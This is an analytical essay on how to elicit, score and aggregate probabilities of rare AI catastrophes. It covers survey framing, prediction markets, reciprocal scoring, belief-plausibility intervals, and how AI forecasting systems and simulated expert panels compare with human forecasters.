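When someone has a feeling about a risk but no method for turning it into a number, the number they give depends heavily on how the question is put. A New York Times podcast once asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. As Karger recalls it, she said she had to be an optimist and put it at about 15%, a figure many people would call alarming.

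The institute found a very large effect of this kind when it surveyed several hundred members of the public alongside the tournament. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, between the figures from the tournament's superforecasters and its experts. The institute then gave the same people a list of unlikely events with their probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

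The survey changed the format and added examples at the same time, so we can't separate their effects. Both probably mattered. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reviews research showing that people generally find "1 in 20" more worrying than "5%". Someone who wants to express a small worry may therefore choose a lower probability in the "1 in X" format. Karger's team later removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained, perhaps meaning only that the event was as unlikely as anything you can name.

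Giving people a known probability for comparison can also help. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger gave the correct figure as about 1 in 50,000. Deaths from stings and lightning have known rates, so researchers can use such questions to test which wording produces the most accurate small probabilities. At the time of the interview, a study led by Pavel Atanasov was running such tests but had forecasts from only a few hundred people.

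At the time, nobody had repeated the survey with experts or superforecasters. The effect on them is likely to be smaller, since they are more used to probabilities and many had already settled on a figure for AI. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of 600. An organiser can check for it by asking each panellist for both a percentage and a "1 in X" answer, some days apart, and discussing any large difference. For reporting probabilities below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests using frequencies and advises against comparing frequencies with different denominators. So "4 in 1,000 against 30 in 1,000" is clearer than "1 in 250 against 1 in 33".

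There is another reason to be suspicious of a very low answer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

The tournament's superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million. Suppose their reasoning has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, and the risk is 1% if it does. That possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the probability, a hundred times the original estimate. Few arguments about a new technology are 99% certain to be sound, so a panel that gives one in a million should explain why it is so sure of its reasoning.

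### Bets that nobody can collect

Markets handle these events even worse than panels do. If a contract pays $1 when AI causes human extinction, nobody will be alive to collect. Fay may think extinction is 25% likely, but she has no reason to pay even one cent for that payout. She could buy the contract to resell when other people become more afraid, but then the price she is willing to pay depends on how afraid she expects them to become.

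For smaller disasters the winners can collect, but they may have to wait decades. Suppose a contract on LEAP's harm event, which has a deadline of 2050, costs 30 cents. Gus is certain the event won't happen. He can buy the opposite contract for 70 cents and receive $1 in 24 years, a return of 1.5% a year. If he can earn 4% in a savings account, he won't buy the contract, even though he thinks the 30-cent price is 30 cents too high. An exchange could fix this by paying interest on the money traders have tied up, but that would not fix the extinction contract.

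Two people can bet on human extinction if the sceptic pays first. Gus gives Fay $100 now, and she repays an agreed sum in 2050 if humanity still exists. At 4% interest, $100 grows to about $256 by then. If Fay puts the chance of extinction by 2050 at 25%, she should accept any repayment up to 256/0.75, or about $342. Gus thinks the chance is close to zero, so he should accept anything above about $257. The sum they agree on gives some information about their beliefs, but it also depends on how much Gus trusts Fay to have the money in 2050.

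A market can also settle on something that people will live to see. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* pays out according to whether the median respondent in the next large survey of AI researchers gives such outcomes more than a 5% chance. The price was 69%, with 49 traders. This solves the payment problem, but the 69% is a forecast of the survey result, so traders can profit by predicting the researchers' answers correctly even if those answers are badly wrong about the risk.

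### Forecasting the other forecasters

In reciprocal scoring, each panel member predicts what other forecasters will say. The organiser can score these predictions as soon as the other forecasters have answered, even if the question won't resolve until 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce honest estimates. If two teams can't communicate, and each expects the other to aim for the truth, each team's best prediction of the other's answer is its own most accurate estimate.

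In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions with outcomes they could check. They randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring or to a proper scoring rule based on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but weaker evidence about extinction questions, because on ordinary questions forecasters have good reason to expect others to end up near the truth.

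The argument for reciprocal scoring fails when a forecaster thinks the others are biased. If she believes the risk is 5% but expects them to say 1%, her best answer is 1%. The tournament's participants badly underestimated AI progress on the questions that have since resolved. Anyone who expected that progress would have lost points under reciprocal scoring by predicting that the others expected it too.

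The 2022 tournament used the method for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. Those who predicted others best tended to be less worried. The fifth of AI experts who were best at this gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Among superforecasters, the figures were 0.088% and 0.38%.

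If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting events, the lower figures deserve more weight. But the top fifth of AI experts was five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters beat experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so they may just have known what their friends would say. AI safety specialists on a panel of ten would have the same advantage. An organiser trying reciprocal scoring should have the panel predict the answers of a separate group that it can't consult.

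In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose asking people to predict others' judgements more widely, for example to identify insightful explanations and effective precautions. They accept that the gains may be modest and reach only one to five years ahead, but argue that the expected number of lives saved would still be very large.

Questions about other people's answers are easy to misread, as LEAP found with one of its first surveys. LEAP reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had instead asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, shows how much that percentage can differ from the probability of rapid progress.

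Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will choose it even if progress isn't. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

LEAP scored this question by squared error, so her best answer would be 36%. If it had scored by the distance between forecast and outcome, her best answer would have been 20%, the share in the likelier case. An expert with this view of the panel who answered 23% would have believed that rapid progress was only about 4% likely. But few people probably did this calculation in the middle of a long survey, with three and a half pages describing the scenarios alone. At least one superforecaster later said he had answered the simpler question, so nobody knows how to interpret the 23%.

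The institute corrected the report but said the error didn't affect its main findings. It defended the wording because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. titotal accepts both points but suggests also asking for the probability directly, and keeping the question about the panel separate. That seems right for a small panel too, since an extra question takes a minute.

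### Should anyone give a number at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and reposted in 2026, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. They ask how a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but there is no set of similar events for extinction from AI. People have suggested animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither is much help in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid using physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI and society. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and stating a guess as a percentage makes it look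 more solid than it is.

They also argue, on political grounds, that a government restricting the release of open AI models owes an explanation to the people who lose the benefits of those models. A panel's estimate of 3% isn't an explanation unless the panel can say how it arrived at that number.

Despite their objection, they think numerical forecasts are good in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. They allow that estimates of extinction risk may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers, which would cover a developer's own panel. They also say that the lack of similar past events is a matter of degree. By the end of 2026, there is a short history of break-ins by AI agents.

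Karger responds to doubts about forecasting by arguing that policymakers rely on forecasts of these risks whether or not they write them down. A government that spends nothing on a risk has in effect judged it to be small. An explicit 3% at least lets a critic say which part is wrong. This is a good argument for writing the number down, but writing it down doesn't make it accurate, and Karger says that researchers know very little about how well people forecast unlikely events.

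Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the trouble is that one number has to express two kinds of uncertainty. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, so you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1 in 3. But you have firm evidence for only one star in six, which Lohn calls the Belief in a star. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4 in 6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from ignorance, and looking at the other three sides would close it.

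An expert can express this with three numbers that add up to 1: how certain she is that a catastrophe will happen, how certain she is that it won't, and how much she doesn't know. For the die, the numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The worried group's 25% could stand for 0.25, 0.75 and 0, meaning that the experts have all the evidence they need and most of it is reassuring. Or it could stand for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, meaning that they know almost nothing, though the little evidence they have is also mostly reassuring. In the second case, a regulator should probably pay for more research before doing anything else.

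A panel could easily adopt Lohn's advice to ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against. Replacing probabilities altogether would be harder. If an expert gives a catastrophe a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997, hardly any outcome could prove her wrong, so the organiser can't score her. The developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and the three numbers give it no rule for weighing ignorance against the consequences. The IDEA protocol already captures some of the same uncertainty by asking for a lowest and highest probability, along with a best guess that the organiser can score.

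### Numbers a decision can use

An organiser can avoid some of these problems by asking about smaller, more frequent harms, such as cybercrime. The FBI publishes the losses reported to it, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031 the figures are $46 billion and $70 billion. The 2026 total will be known long before anyone can say whether progress until 2030 was slow or rapid, so an organiser who wants to score the panel early should also ask for an unconditional forecast.

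Good forecasts of cybercrime wouldn't show that the same people can forecast extinction, just as the tournament's resolved questions didn't show which side to trust on long-run risk. But developers and regulators make many decisions about break-ins, fraud and infrastructure failures, and for those decisions the smaller harms are the right ones to forecast.

When the decision does depend on a rare disaster, it helps to work out first how accurate the probability has to be. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would halve the chance of an AI accident that costs $100 billion. It pays for itself if the chance of the accident is at least 0.1%:

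0.5 × 0.1% × $100 billion = $50 million.

If half the panel says 0.4% and the other half says 3%, both halves should want the safeguard when its break-even point is below 0.4%, so it doesn't matter who is right. If the safeguard costs $500 million, the break-even point is 1% and the disagreement matters. The panel's mean is 1.7% and the geometric mean of its odds gives 1.1%, so by either figure, the safeguard is worth buying. A reader who saw only the combined figure wouldn't know that half the panel thinks the safeguard is not worth its cost.

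Karger recommends this kind of check, citing Matt Clancy's study of whether faster scientific progress is worth its risks. The results depended heavily on whether Clancy used the superforecasters' estimates or the experts'. In such cases, the organiser should report both groups' figures, the range within each group, and the probability at which the decision would change.

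## Can AI forecasters replace or enlarge a small expert panel?

Nine experts spent weeks estimating how much AI would help one kind of ransomware gang. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) later put the same questions to five experts simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The answers took 11 minutes and cost $11. At that price, an organiser could consult a simulated panel every day if its answers were good enough to use.

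### Level with the professionals

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a four-month forecasting contest open to people and programs. Other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning system's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them. But not all of the world's best forecasters enter the cup, and luck has a large effect on the results of any one season.

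Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question. Metaculus reports a lead of 1.25 points for spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 for the summer. On a yes/no question, one point means giving the actual outcome a probability about 1% higher, such as 50.5% instead of 50%, so the teams are now practically level. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

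ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar result. On its scale, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports that on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, the superforecasters' median stood at 75.6 on 11 August 2026 and the best AI system, from the company Cassi, at 76.6. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists the same caveat.

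A bigger difficulty is that AI safety questions rarely have a market price worth copying. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price, and simply copying it scores 70.9. Dominus found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than that, and that even the leads of Cassi and the superforecasters could be luck after accounting for the number of tests. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, reached a similar conclusion about general-purpose models and liquid markets. The contest with the professionals is therefore better evidence for AI safety, although a typical question there, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, comes with far more past data than a question about break-ins by AI agents.

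### Five minutes and 212 sources

Most of these systems are ordinary language models inside a program that makes them do research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one, from the company FutureSearch, whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three sub-agents (copies of a model with separate research tasks) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster answered 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring, though all three may have relied on the same evidence.

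Cassi's system first breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries. It discards old or irrelevant results, has several models make forecasts, and gives their reasoning to another model, which produces the final probability. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites a live test in which removing search worsened the Brier score, making it 3.6 times as large. The review also found that prize-winning bots in autumn 2025 typically called a model about 28 times per question, against 7 for the others.

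Many developers then correct the forecast using the system's record, fitting the same kind of line that Le fitted to market prices, with the raw forecast in place of the price. On Metaculus's yes/no questions this improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016. Some developers also set a floor and a ceiling, so that one misread article can't produce a forecast of 0% or 100%. Both adjustments can make forecasts of rare events worse. If the true probability is 0.1%, a floor of 2% makes the forecast twenty times too high. And if a correction fitted to ordinary questions multiplies the log-odds by 1.5, it turns a raw forecast of 2% into 0.3%, even if those questions included hardly any events that rare.

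### Five experts played by one model

Lorenz and Fritz gave each simulated expert a different character, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. The experts followed the Delphi method, and another copy of the model summarised their answers and reasons between rounds.

Nobody can check the ransomware estimates, so the researchers also tested the method on published results from three sets of hacking exercises. They hid one AI system's success rate, showed the panel the other systems' results, and asked for the missing figure. The errors below are in percentage points, and the last column shows the error from guessing the average of the other systems:

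| Exercises | GPT-5.1: correlation, error | Claude Opus 4.1: correlation, error | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 5.7 | 0.95, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 4.5 | 0.98, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 5.6 | 0.93, 4.9 | 16.7 |

The models had not just memorised the results, because their errors on Cybench were three to four times as large when the researchers didn't show them the other systems' results. But when the researchers hid the systems' names, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym fell below zero. The panels did well mostly because they knew which AI systems were stronger than others, which is very different from knowing how often a gang gets past a company's defences. On CyberGym, the panels' errors were largest when the system being forecast was better than all the others they had seen, which is the normal situation when forecasting next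 year's AI. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time.

These tests also used a single round, so the high correlations don't show that sharing reasons makes simulated experts more accurate. The researchers used two rounds only when comparing simulated panels with human ones, on questions whose true answers are unknown.

In the pilot study on malware, two groups of human experts differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel was within 5.0 points of one group, and the Opus panel was 12.8 points from it. On the ransomware questions the simulated experts were close to the humans on most probabilities but not on quantities. These are the medians for a gang whose AI can solve the hardest exercise:

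| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 12,000 attempts a year for the humans, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus. Yet the two models listed similar obstacles, such as police action and a limited supply of victims.

In the original 2025 study, Murray and colleagues also found that simulated experts matched humans on probabilities. However, the simulated experts often gave lower estimates of quantities than the humans did. Their estimate of the total risk was also lower, by a margin that grew with the AI's ability, and they were less uncertain. The direction of the adjustment needed depends on the model, so an organiser can't correct every simulated panel in the same direction.

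### Why a hundred runs are not a hundred experts

Simulated experts can make the same mistake as each other, as one ransomware question shows. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The organisers wanted estimates of the average payment among victims who pay, and the human experts understood that. Four of the five GPT-5.1 experts and four of the five Opus experts instead multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000.

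Discussion then made the Opus panel worse. Its one dissenter, who had started from $550,000, cut the estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that everyone else was far lower, explaining that it had been "an outlier on the high side for ransom." The GPT-5.1 dissenter kept its estimate and correctly guessed why the others disagreed. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity by reading the models' reasoning, and when they reworded the question, every simulated expert read it as intended. Rerunning the question took minutes, whereas a human panel would have had to meet again.

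Averaging many runs of a model removes the random part of its error but not the part that every run shares. If the shared part accounts for 80% of the expected squared error, a hundred runs are only as informative as about 1.25 independent ones, by the formula for correlated experts. Giving the runs different characters helps little. On the ransomware questions, different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After the second round, the difference between characters had shrunk to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4. Close agreement among characters at the end of a simulated discussion is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain the answer is, and the difference between models is a better one.

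Mixing models from different companies helps more, though they learn from much of the same text and search the same web. *AI forecasting in 2026* recommends combining three to seven forecasts from several families of models. In Metaculus's spring contest, the best single bot trailed the professionals by 4.5 points, and teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points.

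People may have evidence that isn't on the web, and they make different mistakes from AI forecasters, as the ransom question showed. AI can also help people forecast. In an experiment with 991 people that the review cites, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. But if all ten specialists consult the same assistant before answering, its mistakes affect all ten answers. The organiser can avoid this by collecting private first-round answers before showing anyone the AI's forecast, then treating its reasons as one more contribution to the discussion. Publishing the AI and human forecasts separately also keeps disagreements visible. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this for political questions, listing forecasts from three companies' AIs beside the experts' medians.

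One clear advantage of an AI forecaster over an untested specialist is that it can answer hundreds of seed questions without fatigue. The questions must concern events later than the model's training data, because a model trained on the outcomes can't reliably keep them out of its forecasts. The resulting track record also applies to only one version of the system, and developers replace their models every few months.

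### Where safety questions are harder

Many AI safety questions are conditional, such as how likely an attack is if a model reaches a certain ability. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. A new test is under way.

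Causal questions are harder still. Suppose an AI system gives a 15% chance of a disclosed break-in at developers that hire outside inspectors, and 8% at those that don't. Inspectors need not be causing break-ins, since companies may hire them after a scare, and inspectors find incidents that would otherwise stay hidden. To separate these effects, a forecaster can hold other facts fixed, such as whether the company had an incident last year. Ten yes/no facts make 1,024 combinations. No human panel would work through them all, but at $8 each an AI system could do it for about $8,200. Each answer would still be a conditional forecast, so the weakness remains. The institute is testing causal forecasts on Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

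AI systems also tend to underestimate AI, as people do. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one in September. Telling a system to assume fast progress doesn't fix this. According to the institute's experts, the system then raises all its forecasts about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

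Neither outside panellists nor an AI system searching the web can find secret evidence. A developer could give an AI system its internal records, including far more test transcripts than ten specialists could read. But it is unlikely to send them to a competitor's model, and relying on its own model to assess that model's safety is problematic. Running a different model with downloadable weights on the developer's computers avoids both problems. Two models with downloadable weights did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus in Lorenz and Fritz's tests. However, those two, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, were both released after the hacking results, which may have been in their training data.

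None of this supplies a base rate for a new kind of event. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argues that AI's great strength is having time to base almost every part of a forecast on historical rates and detailed analysis. That strength helps less when the history consists of a few incidents from one summer.

### A weekly forecast of catastrophe

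The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless uses AI to forecast events that have never happened. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, began in September 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that it runs every week, and that each model searches the web for itself before giving probabilities, a short explanation and its main sources. The published figure is the median of four models. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results, for catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity:

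| | Caused by AI | From any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By the end of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

A few months earlier, the human experts on the institute's LEAP panel had put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The models' forecasts also differed from one another, with Anthropic's Opus 5 giving 1.5% for 2050 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra giving 7.5%.

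AIRO picks the models that score highest on an index of general ability, with one from each model family. But at launch, two of the four came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so the forecasts behind the median may be less independent than if each model came from a different company. Both companies also have an interest in how dangerous AI appears. There is no evidence that this biases their models' forecasts, but adding models from other companies would be a simple precaution.

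The figures imply that the risk rises steeply. If it is 0.01% in the first year and 0.47% by the end of 2030, the later years must average about 0.14% each, fourteen times the first. That is coherent if one expects AI to become much more capable. AIRO tested this by having each model assume faster progress over the next six months than it had predicted, which raised the model's estimate for 2030 by a factor of about 1.4.

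The institute takes such numbers seriously mainly because of good scores on ForecastBench, but those questions resolve soon and many have ample data, so they can't test a forecast of a 0.01% yearly risk. AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to test. Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that these start at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds, and that we might learn something about the larger risks from losses of that size.

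### When the other trader is a program

AI traders may be willing to research obscure questions for the small profits that thin markets offer. One of Preseen's developers used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, partly because a program can look for errors in hundreds of markets a week. (He told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat it, since his AI had already taken the easy money.)

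Correcting the price that Hana pushed down was worth $14, which is too little to pay a specialist but more than the $8 cost of a forecast. However, a program has to check many markets to find such an error. If one market in ten has one, the program spends $80 to earn $14. It would break even at $1.40 per question, roughly what the leading bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest cost to run. Correcting a 2% price that should be 1% was worth only 31 cents, so errors in small probabilities will probably last longer.

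AI traders may also all make the same trade. In the earlier example, a market of ten traders stopped at 25% when the true probability was 15%. If twenty AI traders with the same tolerance for risk join and all believe 10%, the price falls to 16%, close to the true probability. If a shared mistake leads them all to believe 2%, the price falls to 8%. The market has thirty traders in both cases, so someone who judged its reliability by counting accounts would rate it the same.

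AI traders that treat the current price as evidence could also make price manipulation last longer, as Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts for any trader who trusts the price. AI traders don't always follow their own forecasts. Stair AI (2026), which sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on World Cup matches on Polymarket, and 24% of their bets went against the result their own reasoning favoured.

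The speed of AI programs causes a different problem. A program can read the news of a break-in and accept Gus's old offer within seconds, before he can withdraw it. After losing money this way a few times, he may stop posting offers. One of Preseen's founders predicts in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems will soon dominate Kalshi and Polymarket. A sponsor who opened a market to learn what ten specialists know could lose them if programs trade there too. The sponsor may do better to keep programs out and pay a few dollars to ask an AI system for its probability directly.
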